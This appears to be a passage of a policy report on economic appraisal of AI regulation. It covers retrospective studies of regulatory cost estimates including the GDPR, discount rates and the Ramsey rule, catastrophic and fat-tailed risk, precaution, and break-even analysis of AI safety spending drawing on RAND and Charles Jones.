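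If the rule had stayed in force, a simple before-and-after study would have found that it prevented 63% more injuries than OSHA had predicted, in under a third of the time. But the decline happened without the rule. OMB said the figures strongly suggested that the rule would have been counterproductive. They show that OSHA's baseline was wrong, but they don't support OMB's conclusion, because injuries might have fallen even faster with the rule.

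The same problem makes benefits especially hard to check. Companies have invoices and payroll records for their compliance costs, but nobody records the injuries a rule prevented. OMB mostly compared physical quantities, such as lives saved or tons of pollution, and didn't check the monetary values agencies had assigned to them. Fraas and colleagues looked only at costs and left benefits for a future study.

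### The GDPR's €2.3 billion

The closest digital precedent for the AI Act is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission proposed it in 2012, and it has applied since May 2018. The Commission claimed that a single set of rules would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year.

The saving was supposed to come from replacing 27 different national laws. The European Commission (2012) estimated that the differences between these laws caused about €3 billion a year in unnecessary costs. If the estimated saving covers the same costs, officials expected to remove about three-quarters of them. According to the Commission's full assessment, officials had to revise all their calculations of administrative burden after its internal review board gave an opinion. Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* (2012)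 reports that the British Ministry of Justice thought the new burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

The Commission still cited the €2.3 billion figure in a January 2016 factsheet, after four years of negotiations over the text. In the written question *Benefits of the GDPR*, Körner (2023), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission what the yearly benefit to businesses had actually been.

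CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a paper by France's data protection authority, reviews later research on how the GDPR affected companies. The most recent general study, by Frey and Presidente, found that the profits of technology companies in the EU fell by 2.1% but their sales did not. Other research found that large companies could comply more easily than small ones, and that the law had no negative effect on EU content providers compared with American ones. The effect on the number of AI patents may have been close to zero.

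We can't tell from these results whether the predicted saving of €2.3 billion a year was right. Spread over the 1.65 million EU firms with at least ten employees, it comes to about €1,400 per firm, which is probably too little to detect in company accounts. The fall in profits includes all the law's effects on a company, such as any saving from having one set of rules, the cost of new duties and the loss of data it could no longer use. A fall of 2.1% would cancel out the predicted saving if the affected companies' combined profits had been about €110 billion a year.

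The result suggests that the law cost technology companies more than it saved them. But these companies rely on personal data more than most, and CNIL warns against applying results from online advertising, the subject of many of the studies, to the whole economy. CNIL enforces the law in France, so it has an interest in how people judge the law, and it describes the 2.1% as "only" 2.1%.

Researchers have trouble finding companies to compare with those under the GDPR. Many companies outside the EU changed their practices because of the law, so a comparison with them may understate its effect. Large platforms also changed their rules around the same time, and researchers can easily mistake the effects of those changes for effects of the GDPR.

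CNIL argues that compliance can't be very expensive in a country where enforcement is weak. But careful companies could still spend heavily while others ignore the law, and if so, the average cost would not be close to what either group spends.

CNIL found very few studies of how the GDPR affected individuals. One British estimate values greater control over personal data at £1.1 billion a year, but this figure is for control in general, not for what the GDPR achieved. Seven years after the law began to apply, researchers still could not say whether its total benefits exceeded its costs.

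### Applying the results to AI

Several of these mechanisms should make AI rules cheaper than predicted. AI can do some of the compliance work, companies will find easier ways to meet the requirements, and some will not comply at all, especially where no authority is ready to check.

The number of regulated AI systems could easily grow tenfold in five years, because companies can build them on general-purpose models. The older studies covered sources such as coke ovens, whose numbers don't grow that fast, and even there agencies overestimated the pollution or risk to be removed more often than they underestimated it.

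Suppose officials expect a rule to cover 1,000 systems at €10,000 each. By the time the rule applies, the cost per system has halved and there are ten times as many systems, so the total cost is five times the estimate. The benefits depend on what the new systems do. In the middle column below, the rule prevents €12,000 of harm per system, as officials expected. In the last column, it prevents that much only for each of the original 1,000 systems, and €1,000 for each of the others.

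| | Estimate | New systems equally harmful | New systems nearly harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per system | €10,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Total cost | €10 million | €50 million | €50 million |
| Harm prevented | €12 million | €120 million | €21 million |
| Net benefit | €2 million | €70 million | −€29 million |

A later study of this rule would correctly find that officials had overestimated the cost per system by a factor of two and underestimated the total cost by a factor of five. We could not judge from these findings whether the rule was worth having.

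Harrington and colleagues give a similar example for factories, in which the cost per plant halves and the number of plants doubles, so the total is unchanged. They also assume that each plant pollutes less than expected, which raises the cost per unit of pollution removed. Their example works because a unit of pollution stays the same throughout, whereas an AI system can change. A program that sorted CVs by keyword in 2021 and one that interviews applicants in 2026 both count as one system, but the second can do different kinds of harm and needs different tests. Comparing the predicted cost of the first with the actual cost of the second would be a poor test of the prediction.

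The kind of innovation is also different. In most of the older cases, companies found a cheaper way to remove the same pollutant. With AI, the regulated product itself is changing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the rule. Fraas and colleagues say that technological change unrelated to the rule belongs in the baseline, the part of the analysis where the EPA made most of its mistakes.

Officials should not use the average error in older studies to correct estimates of what AI rules will cost. US agencies often overestimated total costs, but cutting the Commission's 2021 figure for that reason would be a mistake if there turn out to be ten times as many high-risk systems as the Commission expected.

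The studies are more useful for judging how wide the range around an estimate should be. Of the 40 cost estimates that OMB could check, only 12 were within 25% of the actual figure. A few were too high by a factor of 20 or more, including one for a pesticide used on strawberries. A sensitivity test of plus or minus 20% is therefore too narrow even for these rules, which covered products that hardly changed between the estimate and the check.

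Better evidence on AI rules will require some preparation. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies decide, when they adopt a rule, what data to collect, and that they use staggered starting dates to compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to listed uses eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products. That gap would allow only a rough comparison, since CV sorters and medical devices are very different and many companies will prepare early. But even now, before either date, officials could start recording the number of systems and the hours spent on each.

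## Discounting and catastrophic risk

Supporters of strict AI rules often want to prevent very large harms that have not happened yet. To include such a harm in a cost-benefit analysis, officials must estimate how likely it is, decide how much worse a huge loss is than a moderate one, and choose a discount rate for the years until it happens. Economists have argued about the discount rate for decades because of climate change, where much of the harm is far in the future. The rate matters much less for AI if serious harm could come within a few years.

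### The Ramsey rule

The present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years is B / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. Analysts adjust for inflation before discounting. In an example from the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024), a benefit of $103 arrives after a year of 3% inflation. It is worth $100 in today's prices, and $98 after discounting at 2%.

Many economists calculate r with a rule that goes back to the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

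r = δ + η × g

Here δ is impatience, the rate at which society gives wellbeing less weight just because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Aversion to inequality, η, determines how quickly an extra euro loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, an extra euro is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and at η = 2, a quarter as much. If people will be richer in the future, an extra euro will do less for them, so r is higher.

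Economists who agree on the rule can still get very different discount rates. In the debate over climate policy, Nicholas Stern used an impatience of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used 1.5%, 2 and 2% for the same inputs, which gives 5.5%. A climate harm 100 years away counts for about 50 times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

The British Treasury gets its standard rate of 3.5% from an impatience of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%. Of the 1.5%, only 0.5 points are impatience in the ordinary sense, and the other point is for what the Treasury calls catastrophic risk, the yearly chance of an event so devastating that it wipes out all the returns from a policy. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, note that the Treasury's examples of such unpredictable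 risks include "technological disruption". They praise the British approach for taking catastrophic risk into account, but the catastrophe term raises the discount rate and so lowers the present value of preventing a disaster in the distant future.

Discounting future benefits for the risk of catastrophe makes sense for a bridge, which is worth nothing if nobody is left to cross it. It makes less sense for a rule meant to reduce that risk, because the rule would change the discount rate. If a policy cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, the discount rate would fall from 3.5% to 3.4%. Assuming constant national output, and ignoring the lower rates the Treasury uses for distant years, this change is worth about ten months of output. An official who treats the 1% as fixed would miss this benefit.

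### Official rates

US agencies follow Circular A-4, OMB's 2003 instructions for analysing rules. They normally have to calculate costs and benefits at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The Institute for Policy Integrity explains that the 3% rate is an estimate of how society discounts future consumption, while the 7% rate is the return that investors were expected to earn on capital.

In November 2023 OMB replaced both rates with 2%, based on a 30-year average of the return on government bonds. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) lists the other changes. OMB asked agencies to look far enough ahead to capture all the costs and benefits that could affect a decision. It also dropped the default assumption of risk neutrality, under which a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as losing $1 billion for certain. The draft discussed the Ramsey rule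 as another way to set the rate, but OMB cut most of that discussion from the final version.

The draft also had a footnote on catastrophic risk, encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving such a risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter and colleagues welcomed the footnote but wanted OMB to say clearly that even very unlikely catastrophes counted, and to discount irreversible harms at a zero rate. They also proposed a full review for all rules affecting catastrophic risk, regardless of cost. That could have covered the Commerce Department's proposed reporting duty for the largest AI developers, which would have cost far too little to require a full review otherwise.

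The revised 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump signed the White House order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which requires ten repeals for each new rule and instructed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in February. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection to this, based on the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. In April, budget director Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) announced a similar change to the guidance for federal spending programmes, restoring a version from 1992.

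US agencies are therefore back to discount rates of 3% and 7%. OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, uses only the 7% rate to add up costs under the ten-for-one order. In an example from its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it begins in 2025, a year after the base year. Each further year of delay reduces the figure by another 6.5%, so an agency can make a rule look cheaper in the database by starting it later.

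Discount rates have changed less in Europe. The 2023 edition of the European Commission's toolbox for impact assessments recommended 3%. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's appraisal manual, used 3.5% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that, with a separate rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health.

### Near and distant harms

The table gives the share of its value that a harm keeps at each official rate.

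| Discount rate | 3 years away | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (US, 2023 circular) | 94% | 82% | 45% | 14% |
| 3% (EU, and lower US rate) | 92% | 74% | 31% | 5% |
| 3.5%, then falling (UK) | 90% | 71% | 27% | 5% |
| 7% (higher US rate) | 82% | 51% | 7% | 0.1% |

The discount rate can decide whether a policy with distant benefits looks worthwhile. The White House gave the example of the HPV vaccine, which children receive about 40 years before the typical age of cervical cancer diagnosis. It estimated that the average benefit from longer life was $4,500 or more. At a 7% rate, $4,500 is worth only about $300 when the child gets the vaccine, but at 2% it is worth about $2,000.

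Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% reduces the present value of a harm three years away by only 13%. Suppose an AI rule would lower the chance of a €10 billion loss in three years by one percentage point. The benefit is €94 million at 2% and €82 million at 7%. If the rule lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the benefit is €9.4 million or €8.2 million. Experts on AI risk can easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten, and a better discount rate can't settle that disagreement. The baseline matters just as much, because if companies would have taken nine-tenths of the precautions anyway, the benefit also falls by nine-tenths.

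The discount rate matters more if the harm starts soon but lasts forever, as extinction would. A constant yearly loss that begins after three years and never ends has a present value of about 47 times the yearly amount at a 2% discount rate, but only 12 times at 7%. That fourfold difference is small compared with the disagreement over probabilities. But if the loss grew by 2% a year, in line with the growth the economy would otherwise have had, its present value at a 2% discount rate would be infinite.

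### If AI speeds up growth

Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth raises the discount rate. Some researchers think growth could reach 30% a year if AI can do nearly all human work. The table keeps the Treasury's other values, 1.5% for impatience and 1 for η.

| Yearly growth | Ramsey rate | Harm in 3 years keeps | Harm in 10 years keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5% | 90% | 71% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 72% | 34% |
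| 30% | 31.5% | 44% | 6% |

Official rates would take a long time to catch up. The 3% and 7% rates are fixed. The 2023 circular would have updated its rate automatically, but it used a 30-year average, which moves slowly. If bond returns jumped from 2% to 11.5%, the average would rise by only about a third of a percentage point each year.

Preventing AI disasters still matters when growth is fast, because richer people will pay more to avoid a risk of death. If the amount they will pay rises in line with income, and η is 1, this increase cancels out the effect of growth on the discount rate, leaving only the 1.5% for impatience. This is why the Treasury has a lower rate for life and health.

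The other problem is that a disaster would itself change g. If consumption fell by 90%, an extra euro would be ten times as valuable at η = 1 and 100 times as valuable at η = 2. Discounting the benefit of preventing a collapse at the rate for an economy growing by 30% a year assumes that the collapse won't happen.

### The dismal theorem

An extra euro keeps getting more valuable as a catastrophe gets worse. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under common assumptions, this can make the expected loss infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

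The theorem depends on fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are likely enough to affect the average heavily. Stock prices have fat tails, unlike human height. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, notes that the largest monthly rise in the main American share index from 1871 to 2021 was 50.3%. If the index's monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16%.

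Weitzman argues that even if the possible outcomes follow a bell curve, analysts have to estimate its width from limited data. The true width might be much greater than those data suggest. Allowing for this turns the thin-tailed bell curve into a forecast with a fat tail.

The next step is to decide how bad each outcome would be. In the standard model, an extra unit of consumption has a value of c^(−η), where c is consumption as a share of today's. This value rises without limit as c approaches zero. To find how much it is worth to have one more unit available in the future, an analyst multiplies the value in each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This invented example uses η = 2:

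| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Thin-tail chance | Contribution | Fat-tail chance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

With the thin tail, worse outcomes soon add almost nothing to the sum, but with the fat tail, each outcome is a tenth as likely as the one above it and contributes ten times as much, so the sum grows without limit. Taken literally, the result means society should give up almost everything it has today to guarantee itself a little more in the worst case.

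Weitzman was writing about climate change. According to Phillips-Robins, scientists put the chance of more than five degrees of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at about 5%. If the distribution is a bell curve, there is little chance of more than six degrees, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1%. Data on ordinary warming can't easily distinguish the two distributions. There is even less evidence for AI, because nobody has observed a catastrophe of the relevant kind.

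Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The infinity comes from assuming that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable near zero, and people don't behave as though this were true. They accept small risks of death for modest gains, and governments spend little on preventing asteroid strikes. He also found that catastrophe occurred in his climate model only when several things went badly wrong at once, including governments failing to respond as the evidence came in.

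The point about people's behaviour applies equally to AI, but the point about governments is less reassuring, because AI could change faster than they can legislate, whereas climate change gives them decades to adjust.

Phillips-Robins agrees that the expected loss cannot be infinite, since nothing worse can happen to humanity than extinction, and people do trade off some risk of death against other things they value. The analyst can therefore put a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends on the limit. In the fat-tail example, stopping at 1% of today's consumption gives a total of 11, and stopping at 0.1% gives 111. No evidence could show which limit is right. Weitzman made much the same point, and thought economists should be less confident in their cost-benefit estimates when the tail might be fat.

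Even without infinities, the attitude to risk matters a great deal. To remove a 1% chance of a 99% fall in consumption, a risk-neutral society, the default assumption in the current US circular, would pay at most 0.99% of its consumption. With an η of 1.4, the value OMB recommended in 2023, it would pay about 12%. Moving from the current circular to the 2023 version thus multiplies the value of preventing this disaster by 12, while the change in the discount rate would add only 15% if the disaster were three years away.

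### More than one catastrophe

Governments face several possible catastrophes, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that appraising them one at a time can lead to the wrong decision. In their model, averting each catastrophe costs a permanent share of consumption. A society that has paid to avert one catastrophe is poorer, so it feels the cost of averting the next one more.

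Take three catastrophes that are equally bad and equally likely. Society would pay 20% of its consumption to avert any one of them, and doing so would cost 18%. With η = 2, their formulas give these results:

| Catastrophes averted | Most society would pay | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20.0% | 18.0% | +2.0 points |
| Two | 33.3% | 32.8% | +0.6 points |
| Three | 42.9% | 44.9% | −2.0 points |

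Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but doing all three is worse than doing none. The best choice is to do only one, and it doesn't matter which because they are identical.

This is a serious problem for policies that would cost several percent of national income, as a long halt to AI development might, but it hardly affects the rules that governments have appraised. The Commission's highest estimate of compliance costs for the high-risk rules was €500 million a year, about 0.003% of the EU's output. At that scale, officials can appraise an AI rule separately from pandemic policy without much error, unless the rule changes the risk of a pandemic, as one that slowed AI-assisted medical research might.

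### Precaution and maximin

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and should not wait for anyone to calculate the odds. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay if the harm could be serious and irreversible. They accept that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the principle requires.

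Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, objects mainly that both restricting something and allowing it usually carry risks. AI might help cure terrible diseases or it might cause a catastrophe, so a government that wants to be safe has reasons both to restrict it and to leave it alone. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, precautionary regulation delayed it by up to ten years and led to many deaths. Broughel works for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against most regulation.

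Maximin is a more exact version of precaution. A regulator picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, ignoring the probabilities. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that will almost certainly save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect that could harm millions. A regulator following maximin has to reject the drug.

Maximin can also fail to rank the options. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 1%. Extinction is the worst outcome with or without the scheme, so the two options are tied under maximin, even though almost anyone worried about extinction would prefer the 1% chance.

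Sunstein accepts maximin where regulators can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it is fairly cheap. Phillips-Robins doubts that regulators are ever in that position. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had probabilities even when they refuse to state them. Someone who takes the subway evidently thinks a terrorist attack that day is very unlikely. Likewise, a regulator who refuses to spend €1 billion on a rule to prevent a €1 trillion loss is acting as if the rule would lower the probability of that loss by less than 0.1 percentage points.

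This argument shows that regulators must take a position on the odds, but not that they know them. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who said that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that a rough estimate can be improved, and that rules of thumb such as precaution are subject to the same human biases as estimates.

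Broughel generally prefers making society richer and better able to cope with disasters, which he calls resilience, to trying to prevent each one. Across his eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks), he finds resilience clearly best in four and prevention in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But this count is weak evidence unless the scenarios are equally likely and equally serious. In one of the four, such AI is scientifically impossible, which looks much less likely now than when he wrote in 2023. In another, the risk is existential and no policy would work, so resilience is best only because there is nothing else to try.

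He concedes that strict controls can be justified where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of AI software that would probably make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. An analyst using expected values would usually agree. The two methods conflict mainly when the controls are very expensive and the probability of harm could be almost anything.

### Very small probabilities

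Broughel objects that when the possible loss is human extinction, a cost-benefit analysis can justify almost any rule. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. Someone who decides by multiplying the reward by its probability has to hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough.

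The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more. At that value, lowering its probability by one in a billion is worth $600,000, and lowering it by one in a million is worth $600 million. Nobody can tell from evidence which reduction a particular AI rule would achieve, so an official could pick whichever gives the desired answer. An opponent could claim a similar benefit from blocking the rule, since there is presumably some tiny chance that unregulated AI would save humanity from an asteroid.

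The simplest solution is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. Some US agencies already do this, and the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed them to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. But the result can depend on how officials divide up the risk. With a cut-off of one in 10,000, they would ignore the risk from an AI model that had a one in 20,000 chance of causing a disaster. If companies released 200 such models, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%, but officials who assessed each model separately would still ignore it.

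Phillips-Robins raises a deeper problem for cut-offs. Nearly everyone would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives to saving one life for certain. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people. If each such trade is an improvement, a long enough series of them leads to a minuscule chance of saving an enormous number. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was a mistake, even though each step looks reasonable on its own.

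His own solution is to trust extreme estimates less. An analyst who knows the usual benefit of a type of policy should give little weight to a shaky estimate that one such policy will do a billion times more good. On some statistical models, the probability of a benefit falls so quickly as its claimed size rises that a bigger claim makes the policy less attractive. He would still start with a cost-benefit analysis, but would also require a convincing argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous effect.

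For AI, the most direct reply to Broughel is that many experts do not think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that these researchers put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from a different survey, in which 48% of machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The median answer in that survey was 5%.

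Such surveys are weak evidence, because researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects on society, and those who worry about it may be more likely to respond. But the estimates would have to be far too high for Pascal's mugging to be a fair description. If the true probability were a thousand times lower than the median answer, it would still be one in 20,000. American environmental regulators routinely act on cancer risks smaller than that, although those risks affect many people separately, so officials can predict roughly how many lives a rule will save.

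The benefit of a rule depends on both the size of the risk and how much the rule reduces it. If the chance of disaster is 5% and a rule would prevent one in every hundred such disasters, it lowers the probability by one in 2,000. If it would prevent only one in a million, the reduction is one in 20 million, and Broughel's objection applies again. The surveys included no question about how much a rule would reduce the risk. Broughel wants advocates of a rule to show that the problem exists and that their solution would work, and for most AI rules the second is harder to show.

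He accepts that waiting for problems to appear may not work for existential risks, but expects early warning signs. These would help only if governments could act on them in time. If a new rule took as long to apply as the AI Act's main high-risk rules, a warning three years before a disaster would come too late.

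## Break-even analysis of AI safety measures

Break-even analysis lets officials appraise a rule even though nobody can yet say how much that rule would lower the risk of an AI disaster. They work out how much the rule would have to lower the risk for its benefits to cover its costs, then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

In the United States, Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis when important benefits cannot be valued in money. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for counterterrorism rules because it could not estimate how likely an attack was.

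### The calculation

The formula is

required risk reduction = cost ÷ loss avoided

To break even, a measure that costs $10 billion and might prevent a $1 trillion loss has to lower the probability of that loss by one percentage point. That means removing a fifth of the risk if the probability starts at 5%, and all of it if the probability starts at 1%.

If p is the starting risk, s the share of it that the measure removes, L the loss and C the cost, the measure breaks even when p × s × L = C. The official can solve for whichever number is least certain. For the $10 billion measure:

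| Share of risk removed | Starting risk needed, for a $1 trillion loss | Loss needed, for a starting risk of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | $200 billion |
| 50% | 2% | $400 billion |
| 20% | 5% | $1 trillion |
| 10% | 10% | $2 trillion |
| 1% | 100% | $20 trillion |

The cost and the probability have to cover the same period. If the measure costs $10 billion every year, it has to lower the risk by one percentage point every year. If the money is spent now and the loss would come in ten years, a 7% discount rate raises the required reduction to about two points. Any benefits that officials can price are subtracted from the cost first, so if the measure also prevents $2 billion of ordinary fraud, it has to lower the risk by only 0.8 points instead of one.

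A cheap rule can break even with a very small reduction in risk. At the highest cost anyone suggested, about $12 million a year, the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by about one in 80,000 to break even. With the department's own estimate of the hours and California's wage for developers, the required reduction is about one in 2.2 million. Anyone who takes AI disasters seriously would probably accept either threshold. But a report prevents nothing by itself, so the department would also have to explain what it would do with the information.

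### Two RAND reports

In October 2025, RAND, a non-profit US research organisation, published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (Jackson and Frelinger), which examines what must be true for AI safety measures to be worth their cost. It covers preventing incidents, limiting the damage and responding afterwards. Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) says the costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest incidents would fall well short of a national catastrophe.

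One useful comparison is the faulty software update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which crashed Windows computers at airlines and many other companies. Jackson puts the cost at more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. For incidents of that size, it is easier to state the threshold as a frequency:

| Yearly cost of the measure | Incidents it must prevent, counting US losses | Counting worldwide losses |
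|---|---|---|
| $100 million | One every 50 years | One every 130 years |
| $1 billion | One every 5 years | One every 13 years |
| $10 billion | Two a year | One every 16 months |

A response plan that halves the damage from an incident has to work on twice as many incidents to pay for itself as a measure of the same cost that prevents the incident entirely. But a plan for restoring crashed computers is useful whatever crashed them, while a preventive measure may cover only one cause.

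RAND's second report, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, came out in March 2026. According to a summary on Society Speaks, a public discussion site, it is a break-even analysis of whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

The case for safety research need not depend on preventing a catastrophe if the analysis also counts the benefits of more reliable AI. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion a year. To pay for itself through incidents alone, it would have to prevent two the size of CrowdStrike's in the United States every year, which would be difficult. But if AI adds $1 trillion a year to the economy, and the programme makes systems reliable enough to raise that by 1%, or $10 billion, it breaks even without preventing any disaster.

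Jackson argues that AI incidents may become regular and that their costs reduce what a country gains from AI. A country that gets advanced AI second but handles incidents better could therefore end up ahead of the country that got it first. If Jackson is right, a break-even calculation based on a single disaster leaves out much of the value of safety measures.

There is little evidence on how well the measures would work. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US experts assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They doubted that most were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical with each round. Feasibility is a separate question from effectiveness, and it doesn't change the break-even threshold, because nobody pays for a measure that Congress never passes. The threshold rises only if companies pay for a measure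 that then fails.

### Putting a price on deaths

When the loss consists of deaths, officials price it with the value of a statistical life, for which US agencies generally use about $10 million. This figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for being killed. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists usually estimate the figure from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

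The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies it to human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% risk that AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual US output per person, about $86,000. If the risk is spread over 20 years, the amount comes to $5,000 a year, or 5.8% of output per person. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

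The calculation gives the most that people would pay to remove the entire risk. Spending 1% of GDP would cost each person $17,200 over 20 years, and would break even if it lowered the risk of death by 0.17 percentage points. That is about a sixth of the risk if the starting risk is 1%, but if the starting risk is 0.1%, the spending would not break even if it removed all of it.

Spending on safety can also break even and still be too high. Suppose each 1% of GDP spent on safety halves the remaining risk. The first percent removes half the original risk, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. With a starting risk of 1%, net benefits are highest at about 2% of GDP. Society could spend nearly 6% and still break even, but it would have wasted most of the last 4%.

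The best level of spending changes a lot with effectiveness. These results use the same prices, with spending in percent of GDP a year for 20 years:

| Starting risk | Each 1% of GDP halves the remaining risk | Each 1% of GDP removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 5% | 4.3% | 10.6% |

If safety spending is less effective, the justified budget may be smaller or larger, depending on the starting risk. A less effective programme isn't worth starting when the risk is 1%, but it is at 5%, where it needs much more money than a more effective programme to reduce the risk.

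Jones's own model is more elaborate, but its results vary in a similar way. In most scenarios, it justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. *What's the Price Tag for Preventing an AI Apocalypse?* (Gilson, 2026) reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the size and timing of the risk, how well spending works, and other inputs. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP, or about $2.5 trillion a year for the United States. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would not have helped, so the other two-thirds must average about 12%.

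The 8% average depends as much on the range of inputs Jones chose as on AI itself. An official who thinks the risk is real but that money can't reduce it should spend nothing, while one who thinks research would work well might spend more than 8%. The results also don't show that any particular rule is worthwhile. Jones is mainly interested in safety research, perhaps paid for by a tax on AI chips, and money spent on compliance paperwork could be far less effective.

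Jones compares AI with Covid, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. He estimates that the United States gave up around 4% of GDP to slow its spread. At $10 million per life and today's output per person, that loss would break even if it lowered the average person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of Covid's death rate. The comparison shows that a rich country will accept large losses to avoid deaths, but it is weak evidence of what Americans would pay to avoid a risk they can't see. They could see people dying of Covid, and much of the lost output came from people choosing to stay at home.

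Jones's first step also applies a price estimated from small risks to a much larger one. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying probably cannot pay $1 million to avoid a one in ten chance. The problem is smaller if a 1% risk is spread over 20 years, which is only about one in 2,000 a year, than if the danger is concentrated in the next two or three years.

The calculation is also conservative because it counts only living Americans, although extinction would kill nearly eight billion other people too. Shulman and Thornley likewise find in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this argument rather than on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most, because the longtermist argument would also justify extreme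 sacrifices by people alive today.

### Growth against extinction

AI might also make people much richer, so Jones had earlier asked how much extinction risk they should accept in return. In the simplest version of the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time, keep its gains and face no further risk.

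Another year of AI is worthwhile if a 10% rise in consumption outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything. This holds as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes this ratio starts at six. It rises as people get richer, and when it reaches ten, they should stop using AI. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer (η).

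| η | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

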